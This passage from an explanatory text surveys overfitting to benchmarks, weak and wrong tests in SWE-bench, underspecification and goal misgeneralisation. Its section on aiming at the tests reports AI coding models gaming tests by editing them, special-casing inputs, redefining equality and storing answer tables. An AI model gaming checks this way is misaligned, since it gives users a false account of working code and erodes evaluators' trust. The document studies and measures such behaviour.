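Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison, because their final rankings use held-back examples and no test set has to be rebuilt. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the public and final rankings in 120 competitions, across many kinds of data and model, and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

Several explanations fit this record. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who react only when a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that standard training produces a narrow range of models. The random lists in the attack are possible submissions, but no normal training run would produce them, so the class of models that matters may be small enough for uniform convergence to hold.

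*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds a third reason, that image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of images. If their mistakes were independent, exactly one of them would be right on 32% of the images, and luck on those images would decide which model looked better. If they share enough mistakes that exactly one is right on only 15%, the random error in the comparison falls by about a third.

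Recht and colleagues had little evidence to favour any one explanation. All the explanations depend on how people happened to use the tests, so the good record of image benchmarks doesn't guarantee similar results in a field where researchers have different habits, or for anyone who sets out to raise a score.

### Leaked questions and selective reporting

A language model's test questions can end up in its training data, because developers train on text from the web, which may include those questions and their answers. Suppose a model can answer 60% of questions of a certain kind, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of a 1,000-question benchmark. It will score 20% + 0.6 × 80% = 68%, and repeating the test will give 68% again. Testing it on 1,000 newly written questions would reveal the gap, since eight points is nearly four times the standard error of the difference between the two scores.

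As in the ImageNet episode, the new questions in that comparison may also be harder. Older models can help to distinguish a leak from harder questions. If a model whose training text predates the benchmark also loses eight points, the new questions are harder, but a leak is more likely if only the later models do.

Keeping the questions private prevents most leaks, but if the leaderboard is public, developers can still adapt to the scores, as they can in a Kaggle competition. Selective reporting adds to the problem. Suppose a company privately tests ten variants on 1,000 questions and the leaderboard shows only the best score. If each variant has a true accuracy of 80% and their mistakes are independent, that score will be about 82% on average.

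### Humanity's First Exam

Newly written questions can also show whether a model's success depends on the exact wording. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of the 136 question families has an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. They published 112 of the questions and kept the rest private to limit leaks.

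They put every question to each of 18 models six times. The usual score is the share of single answers that are right. Their stricter score is the probability that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which makes sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. For one question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is

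C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The family's score is the product over its four questions. A single slip is expensive. If a model answers three of the questions perfectly and gets the fourth right five times out of six, its single-try score for the family is 96%, but its strict score is 5/15, or 33%.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on the strict measure. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure.

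The strict score is lower because it measures something different from the single-try score, which correctly measures how often one answer is right. The drop is therefore not a sign that anyone had overused the test. The variants were about as hard as the originals, so they gave no evidence that models had memorised the originals. The top five models' mistakes cluster on particular questions. If the mistakes had fallen at random, about 3% of the time on every question, these models would have got sixteen out of sixteen only 60% of the time, but they managed 86%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

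Among the twelve best models, most question families with any failures had them on just one question, and models from different companies often failed the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. A benchmark with one question per skill could easily have left that question out.

About 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading an image. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a well-known riddle when a key condition was different. That answer would have counted as correct on a test that used the original riddle.

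Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong, so the scores don't measure performance in everyday use. This selection lowers scores most for the models in the panel, which is one reason it matters that 16 of the 18 tested models came out after the question-writing ended.

The human comparison also has a selection effect. Four people tried each of the 315 candidate questions, and 80.3% of their answers were right. The researchers then dropped every question that two or more of the four got wrong. On the questions in the final test, 90.8% of the answers were right. Nobody gave people the variants or asked them to repeat the test. A person who was right 90.8% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four questions in a family right on the first try only 68% of the time.

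## A program written to pass a set of tests

AI systems also write software, and a program is a hypothesis because it maps each input to an output. The tests its author can see are the training sample, and the share the program fails is its training error. The population is every input the program will receive in use, and the correct label for each input is the output that the person who asked for the program wanted.

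### Three sorting programs

Suppose we ask for a program that puts a list of numbers in ascending order, and supply three tests. The program must turn [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3], turn [5, 4] into [4, 5], and leave [7] as it is. Here are three programs that pass, with their error on lists of ten whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to 100:

| Program | Tests passed | Output for [2, 1, 2] | Error on random lists |
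|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the list | 3 of 3 | [1, 2, 2] | 0% |
| Looks up the three stored answers, and returns any other list unchanged | 3 of 3 | [2, 1, 2] | over 99.9999% |
| Deletes repeated values, then sorts | 3 of 3 | [1, 2] | 37% |

The lookup table works like the memorising spam filter. Deleting repeats is a more realistic mistake, and the error it causes depends on the distribution of lists. If the numbers run up to a million, only about one list in 22,000 contains a repeat, so the error falls from 37% to 0.0045%.

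The clerk's emails were a random sample, but somebody chose these tests by hand, so the rule of three gives no limit on the error. A well-chosen test can be more useful than many random ones. A single list with a repeat is enough to rule out the third program, provided the person writing the tests thinks to include one.

Passing random tests would not guarantee much by itself either. A program of 1,000 characters takes up to 8,000 bits, so there are up to 2^8,000 candidates. With that many, the finite-class bound needs about 55,000 random tests to guarantee an error below 10%, far more than most programs ever get. We trust a tested program largely because we assume its author was trying to write a sorting program and not just something that passes the tests. That assumption is about the author's inductive bias, and it can fail when the author is a search procedure.

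### Patches that failed a second test suite

Automated program repair provided early evidence of this. GenProg, a repair tool, takes a faulty program and its tests, then deletes code or copies in code from elsewhere in the program. It keeps and recombines the more successful variants until one passes every test. A similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, tries single random edits.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues checked such patches against tests that the tools had not used. They collected 998 faulty programs that students had submitted for six exercises in a beginners' course. Each exercise had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the exercise description, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, to cover every branch of a model solution.

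In the main experiment, the repair tools tried to fix 778 of the programs using only the instructor's tests. One tool found patches for 60% of them and the other for 57%. Every patch passed all the tests its tool had used, but the median patch passed only 75% of the other suite. Patches were worse when the tools had fewer tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was at least as likely to break something else as to fix the program. The students overfitted too, and the difference between their corrections and the tools' was not statistically significant.

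One repair gave a program a perfect test score but made the program worse. A student's program for the median of three numbers was wrong for one of the six possible orders of three different numbers (largest, smallest, middle). This time GenProg used the generated tests and found a patch that passed all six tests. But the patched program returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. It therefore returns 8 for 6, 2 and 8, and 2 for 8, 6 and 2, although the median is 6 in both cases. The program is now wrong for two of the six orders, neither of which was in the generated tests.

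*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) found that, on 224 bugs, adding automatically generated tests changed which patches the repair tools of that period produced but was not effective at turning wrong patches into right ones.

### Too few tests

For AI coding systems, much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. Each task starts from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the developers later fixed. The AI system gets the report and the unfixed code, and writes a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes the developers' tests, which the system does not see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen the tasks and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

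SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of the developers' tests on accepted patches from three AI systems, and 7.8% of the patches failed. They then used a language model to search for tests on which a patch and the human fix behave differently, and found one for 29.6% of accepted patches.

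A difference alone doesn't make a patch wrong, because the report may not specify every behaviour. Wang and colleagues examined 77 such patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. In one task, a geometry program reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The AI system's patch switched the check off in the affected mode, so the program accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. The researchers estimated that weak tests had inflated the systems' scores by about six percentage points.

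Later studies found more errors by using stricter checks. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests written by a language model, corrected how the benchmark reads test results, and found 169 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had a language model write deliberately wrong patches, kept those that passed the existing tests, and generated new tests to reject them.

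Yu and colleagues applied their tests to 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading systems and rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The *UTBoost* tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches. The top system fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. One of the new tests checks that a database tool converts a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion had passed.

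A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. SWE-Bench Pro is a later benchmark, and the best system at the time solved only 46% of its tasks. The new tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

People who maintain the software reject even more patches than these tests do. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares the benchmark's results with the decisions of four maintainers from three of its projects. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those.

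METR used this 68% as the standard, so a system with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. On that scale, the maintainers' scores were 24 points lower than the benchmark's, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, but others only had poor style, so the comparison measures more than wrong behaviour. The AI systems also could not revise their work after comments, and the newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

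### Wrong tests

A test can also reject a correct program, which is the equivalent of a wrong label in the training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them, and sorted most of these into two kinds:

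- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details that the solution didn't need. One test file loads a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name crashes the test.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked things that nobody had asked for. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

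The audit covered tasks that a model had trouble with, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. A system that solved every task except these 82 would score 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

METR's maintainers found much less of this problem. They reviewed patches the benchmark had rejected for 27 tasks, and they would have accepted a patch for only one of those tasks. The two results are compatible, because a patch can fail an unfair test and also be bad for other reasons.

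Faulty tests favour systems that were trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that this parameter had been added in a particular version of the software, so the model had apparently been trained on the real project's history.

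OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Reviewers working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. Fewer than 73% of the tasks are sound by either count, so a system that scores 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and were the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks. Memorised or copied solutions may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

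Making tests stricter can introduce new errors into them. Yu and colleagues checked their strengthened tests by hand and found that 53 of the 500 suites required details specific to the human fix, so they had to correct those suites.

### Aiming at the tests

A system may also write code to satisfy the tests when it could tell that the code doesn't do the task. A test score alone rarely reveals this, because a program that does the task can get the same score. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured this behaviour by altering the tests of existing benchmarks so that no program could both follow the task description and pass. For example, if the correct value of f(2) is 4, they changed a test to expect 5, or added a test that expects 5 next to the one that expects 4. They told the models to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so a model could pass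 only by breaking its instructions, and one that followed them would score 0%.

With one value altered per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of short, self-contained programming problems. Some models edited the tests. Others checked for the exact test input and returned the expected output, a practice called *special-casing*. Some code redefined "equals" to make every comparison true. A program could satisfy both f(2) = 4 and f(2) = 5 by counting calls to the function and returning a different answer the second time.

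Zhong and colleagues also tried changing the conditions, using the version with contradictory tests:

| Change | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions to stop and report faulty tests (short problems) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| An option to stop and ask for a human (SWE-bench) | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and ask for a human (SWE-bench) | o3 | 49% | 12% |
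| Several attempts with feedback instead of one (SWE-bench) | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The option to stop made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1, but making the tests read-only did help, because that model cheated mainly by editing them. The large effect of instructions suggests that some of these models were treating the tests as the real request. That is reasonable when a user says "pass all tests", but these users had also said what the program should do.

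Newer models seem to do this less, at least on comparable tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that the rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that the behaviour had only moved to harder tasks. The behaviour was far more common on ambiguous problems, though there were only nine of those. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 37.5% for that model on impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the instructions warned against such shortcuts. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

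When a task is possible, the three causes are harder to separate. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked AI systems to build 30 large programs, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The systems could see a full description of each program and tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test requires both in a single query.

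Every leading system passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were often far lower. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 for some over 25,000 lines. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In the most blatant case, a system asked to write a compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests.

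Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the system optimised for the score rather than the task. This seems too broad. A table of stored answers clearly qualifies, but a system that builds each feature properly and then fails to make them work together may have lacked the ability to do so. Weaker models had larger gaps, which limited ability explains at least as well as reward hacking does. The hidden tests show that a program is wrong in either case, but finding out why requires reading the code.

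### Hidden tests and random inputs

A lookup table is useless against hidden tests, because its author doesn't know which answers to store. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero, although the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. But hiding tests doesn't add missing ones or correct wrong ones. SWE-bench has always hidden its tests from the systems it scores, yet it still accepted the 2,184 patches that Yu and colleagues rejected. Hidden tests also become less reliable if developers keep adjusting their systems to the scores.

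*Property-based testing* replaces hand-written examples with random inputs and general rules about the output. Koen Claessen and John Hughes made the method popular with QuickCheck, a tool they introduced in 2000. For a sorting program, two properties are enough:

- No number in the output is smaller than the one before it.
- The output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

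The computer can check both without knowing the right answer in advance, so it can try thousands of lists quickly. The lookup table fails nearly at once. If the numbers run from 1 to 100, a hundred random lists of ten will almost certainly expose the program that deletes repeats too. If they run to a million, the chance falls below 1%. So whoever writes the generator still has to think about which inputs might cause trouble.

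The properties must also be complete. With only the first one, the program that deletes repeats passes every test, and so does a program that always returns an empty list. Most software can't be described so neatly. The task behind the `get_annotation` test was to make a diagram tool show the types of a program's variables, and it is hard to say what must be true of every correct diagram without describing the whole tool.

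### Review and proof

A human reviewer can recognise a table of stored answers without running it, and can object to a test that asks for the wrong thing. But reviewers are inconsistent. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had accepted. Zhao and colleagues also point out that AI systems now write more code than any developer can review. Language models can do some of the reviewing. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the models caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

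*Formal verification* replaces examples with a proof. Someone writes a *specification*, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program satisfies it for every possible input. For sorting, the specification is the two properties above. Once the proof is complete, the program has no errors relative to the specification, regardless of the number of tests or the distribution of inputs.

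But the specification may not match what people want. If it leaves out the second property, a program that always returns an empty list can be proved correct. The proof checker cannot detect the omission, but a person might by reading the specification or trying it on a few examples. For a large system, though, the specification can itself be long and hard to read.

Most existing software has no specification to prove anything against. In March 2014, Smith and colleagues found that only 43 of the 4,685 Python-related packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, relied on the most popular Python library for writing specifications. Some repair tools get around this by deriving logical requirements from the existing tests. Le, Thung and colleagues found in 2018 that these tools also overfit, because requirements derived from a few examples are unreliable for cases the examples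 leave out.

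## Fifty image classifiers with the same test score

Many programs in the last section scored well because their tests were too few or wrong. Researchers can test an image classifier much better, using tens of thousands of correctly labelled held-out images. But like the office's clean test on English mail, this test covers only inputs from the same source as the training images.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compared networks that such a test cannot distinguish. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines all the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection.

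They then gave all the copies *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular ability. Some of these tests damaged the standard test images, for example by blurring them. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual settings. These are the average accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points:

| Test | ResNet-50: average | ResNet-50: spread | BiT: average | BiT: spread |
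|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |

The best and worst of 50 values typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart. For ResNet-50, that gap is half a point on the standard test and about 11 points on pixelated images. A copy's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the damaged images.

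Models with similar average scores can also behave differently on individual images. The ResNet-50 copies scored nearly the same on ObjectNet, but two of them typically gave different answers for 51% of the images. On standard images of the same kinds of object, they differed on 24%.

### Variation and a common drop

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many rules that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when those rules behave differently on data from other distributions.

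All 50 copies did much worse on pixelated images than on clear ones. The pixelated images may be harder, as most of the evidence suggested was true of the images in the rebuilt ImageNet test, so the shared drop is not in itself a sign of underspecification.

A drop shared by all the classifiers can also come from *shortcut learning*, where a model relies on a feature that goes with the label in the training data but not in every situation that matters. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so a network that ignored them would have scored lower on the standard test. Every well-trained copy would therefore learn to use them and do worse on unmarked skin.

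Such a shortcut raises a model's score on a held-out set from the same source. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports an experiment that strengthened the link between vehicle colour and type in the training images. The detector's score for trucks rose by 4.2% on test images with the same bias and fell by 21% on unbiased ones.

Variation between seeds needs a different explanation. If two copies have the same standard score but one is ten points better on pixelated images, training for standard accuracy did not favour the better rule, and the seed determined which copy learned it. A model can therefore learn the better rule without losing standard accuracy, whereas with the ink marks there is a real trade-off.

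Test scores are noisy, so differences between the copies are meaningful only if they are larger than chance would produce. D'Amour and colleagues compared the differences with those expected if errors fell on the copies at random. The differences on the standard test were no larger than expected, but differences as large as those on ObjectNet would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50).

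They found the same pattern in a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies differed only in some of their starting weights. They scored each copy by its *AUC*, the probability that it gives a diseased eye a higher risk score than a healthy one. The copies' AUCs varied more on 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 standard test photographs. Small tests give noisier scores, but the difference between the two standard deviations was about 2.5 times its standard error. Two copies gave about equally reliable risk estimates for every familiar type of camera, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one.

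D'Amour and colleagues tested fifteen versions of a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, with five seeds for each of three designs. The versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on the standard measure. The researchers then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread out, so the versions had relied to different degrees on hospital routine. In two versions that differed only in seed, the decisions that flipped in one were mostly about different patients or times from those that flipped in the other. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on the standard test.

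### A hundred language models and word overlap

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already run a similar experiment with BERT, a language model from 2018. They fine-tuned 100 copies to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies all started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

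On 9,815 held-out examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They all gave the right answer to 6,526 of the examples and a wrong answer to 526.

One shortcut for this task is to answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. McCoy and colleagues tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that includes many for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. The correct answer is "no" for every pair in this table except those in the standard test, and guessing would score 50%:

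| Test | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Some copies had learned to use word order for simple swaps, and others had not. Every copy failed on the passive sentences in the last row, so retraining with new seeds would not have produced one that handled them.

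According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the copies that relied on the shortcut were in separate valleys of the training loss from those that didn't. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five separately pretrained versions of a larger BERT and found that the pretraining seed also mattered. McCoy and colleagues suggest using training data with a wider range of sentence structures, or models with a stronger inductive bias.

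### Two rules that agree on all the training inputs

Suppose two rules h and g give the same answer to every input that the training distribution can produce. Then they have the same training error, the same held-out score and the same population error on that distribution, no matter how many examples we collect. On a new distribution, their errors can differ by as much as the rules disagree:

|new error of h − new error of g| ≤ P[h(x) ≠ g(x)], for x from the new distribution

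With two possible labels, one rule can be right on all the new inputs and the other wrong on all of them.

The ten-bit parity functions show why fresh examples no longer help. Ten fresh examples exposed a wrong choice earlier because their first bits were random. If the source produces only strings that start with 0, the rule that includes position 1 and the one that leaves it out are both perfect on that source. Separating them takes a few labelled strings that start with 1, because even a million held-out examples from the source would all start with 0.

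D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology. In the standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects β others per day at the start and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so we can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately. For instance, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 1.1 with D = 1 both give growth of 0.1 per day.

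The share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD. For a city of a million, the formula gives a peak of about 153,000 people infected at once with the first pair of values, and about 4,300 with the second. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would be enough to choose between these forecasts, whereas more data from the early weeks would only make the estimate of the growth rate more precise.

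### A bound for a new distribution

A classic theorem limits how much worse a rule can do in a new setting. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a learner with plenty of labelled examples from an old distribution and few or none from a new one. For every rule h in a class, their bound is

new error of h ≤ old error of h + ½d + λ

- The *old error* is the population error on the training distribution.
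- The *divergence* d compares the inputs. We take two rules from the class and measure how often they disagree on old inputs and how often on new ones. The term ½d is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of rules.
- The term λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single rule in the class can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on a new input, either h* is also wrong or the two rules disagree. The new error of h is therefore at most the new error of h* plus the rate at which the rules disagree on new inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on old inputs by at most ½d. The disagreement rate on old inputs is at most the old error of h plus the old error of h*. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

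For the parity functions, suppose the old strings all start with 0 and the new ones are random. The error on the old strings is zero, and λ is zero because the true rule is in the class. The two candidates never disagree on the old strings and disagree on half of the new ones, so ½d is 50%. The bound is therefore 50%, which holds, though the chosen rule's error on the new strings may be zero.

We can estimate the old error from held-out labels and the divergence from unlabelled inputs of both kinds, but *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating λ usually requires at least some labels from the new distribution. Suppose two offices receive exactly the same mix of mail, 30% of it newsletters. The first office wants to keep newsletters, and the second regards them as spam. The inputs are identical, so the divergence is zero, and unlabelled mail can't reveal that the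 offices disagree. But every filter mislabels each newsletter for one office or the other, so λ is at least 30%, and a filter that is perfect for the first office has an error of 30% at the second.

Users of the bound often assume that λ is small. *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a New Divergence Measure* (2014) gives a bound that needs no new labels, but only under an added assumption about how the two settings are related. Such an assumption can rule out a case like the second office only if it requires the same input to have the same correct label in both places.

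Many training methods try to lower the divergence by making a network's internal values similar for old and new inputs. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out that this can increase λ. The danger is real when the images contain shortcuts, such as a background that tends to go with the label. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared methods on image collections of this kind. Most of the existing methods it tested generalised poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. Matching the inputs can align the backgrounds of two collections instead of the objects.

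The divergence term is also a problem for large networks. If a class can fit any labels on the sampled images, it contains two rules that agree on every old image and disagree on every new one. The estimate of ½d is then 100%, so the bound is vacuous.

### The coin at the end of the level

An *agent* is a system that takes a series of actions, usually after training to earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

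"Go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward in every such level. Testing the agent on held-out levels from the same generator would not show which one it had learned. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent still acts capably in the new setting, but its behaviour fits a different goal from the one its reward represented. They argue that this is potentially more dangerous than a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

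The success rate can hide the failure, because an agent that ignores coins still touches some by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the standard agent may have gained the extra 3.6 points only by avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues point out that the task was underspecified. But unlike the 50 image networks, their agents behaved consistently from seed to seed, because their inductive bias resolved the ambiguity the same way every time. Variation between seeds is therefore good evidence of underspecification, but consistent behaviour is no evidence against it. Retraining would not have exposed the error, but testing the agents on a few levels with the coin elsewhere did.

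Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

It can be hard to say which goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards were consistent with seeking either yellow objects or lines, so this choice is an error only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

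### Accuracy on the line

In these examples, researchers mostly picked changes they expected to cause trouble. For many other changes, the standard test is a good guide. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and compared each one's accuracy on old and new data. The models lay close to a straight line when plotted on a *probit* scale, which converts each accuracy to the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

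The line accounted for 99.5% of the variation on a rebuilt CIFAR10 test, 99.6% on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Accuracy was usually lower on the new images, by a predictable amount. On the rebuilt CIFAR10 test, a model that scored 90% on the old images would score about 81% on the new ones, and one that scored 95% would score about 88%.

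Ben-David and colleagues' bound only puts an upper limit on the new error, so it doesn't predict this pattern. Miller and colleagues offer a simplified explanation in which the two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points in a space of many dimensions. The shift changes the size of the clouds and moves them in a random direction. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction any given classifier uses, so the move hardly favours one classifier over another. The departure from a straight line shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions. The argument fails if somebody picks the direction with the classifiers in mind. HANS is such a test, because its designers built it around the shortcuts they expected models to take.

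These results are compatible with the spread among the 50 networks, because the line is drawn through models that differ widely in accuracy, while the 50 copies all fall at nearly the same point on it. On every test in the first table, BiT beats ResNet-50 by far more than the spread between copies. So the standard test is a good way to choose between the two designs, but not among copies of one design.

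For some shifts, there is no line. The task in Camelyon17 is to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and photograph tissue differently. Networks with 95% accuracy on the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Adding random noise to CIFAR10 images also weakened the relation. The line explained 44% of the variation in accuracy when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, and 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

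The slope can reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that when models memorise wrong labels and the data contain irrelevant features, the models with higher accuracy on old data can have lower accuracy on new data.

### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Anyone who wants to check whether accuracies fall on a line needs labels for the new data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to do without them:

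1. Take many networks trained for the same task, and measure how often each pair agrees on old inputs and on new ones.
2. Fit a straight line through these pairs on the probit scale.
3. Use that line to convert a network's known accuracy on old inputs into a prediction for new ones.

The method works because the line for agreement nearly coincides with the line for accuracy. For a network that scores 95% on CIFAR10, the agreement line predicts 88.6% on one rebuilt test, and the accuracy line predicts 87.9%. On another rebuilt test, the two lines differ more, and the prediction is about four points too high. On average, the predictions were within two points wherever the agreements fell on a line. On Camelyon17 the agreements did not fall on a line, which was a correct sign that the accuracies would not either. Baek and colleagues found no such match between the two lines for other kinds of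 model, such as random forests.

This is useful evidence where labels are expensive, but it cannot replace the missing term in the bound. The mail is the same at the second office, so every pair of filters agrees as often as before. The method would predict no loss of accuracy, although the true loss could be 30 points. Baek and colleagues accept that no method can work for every shift without further assumptions.

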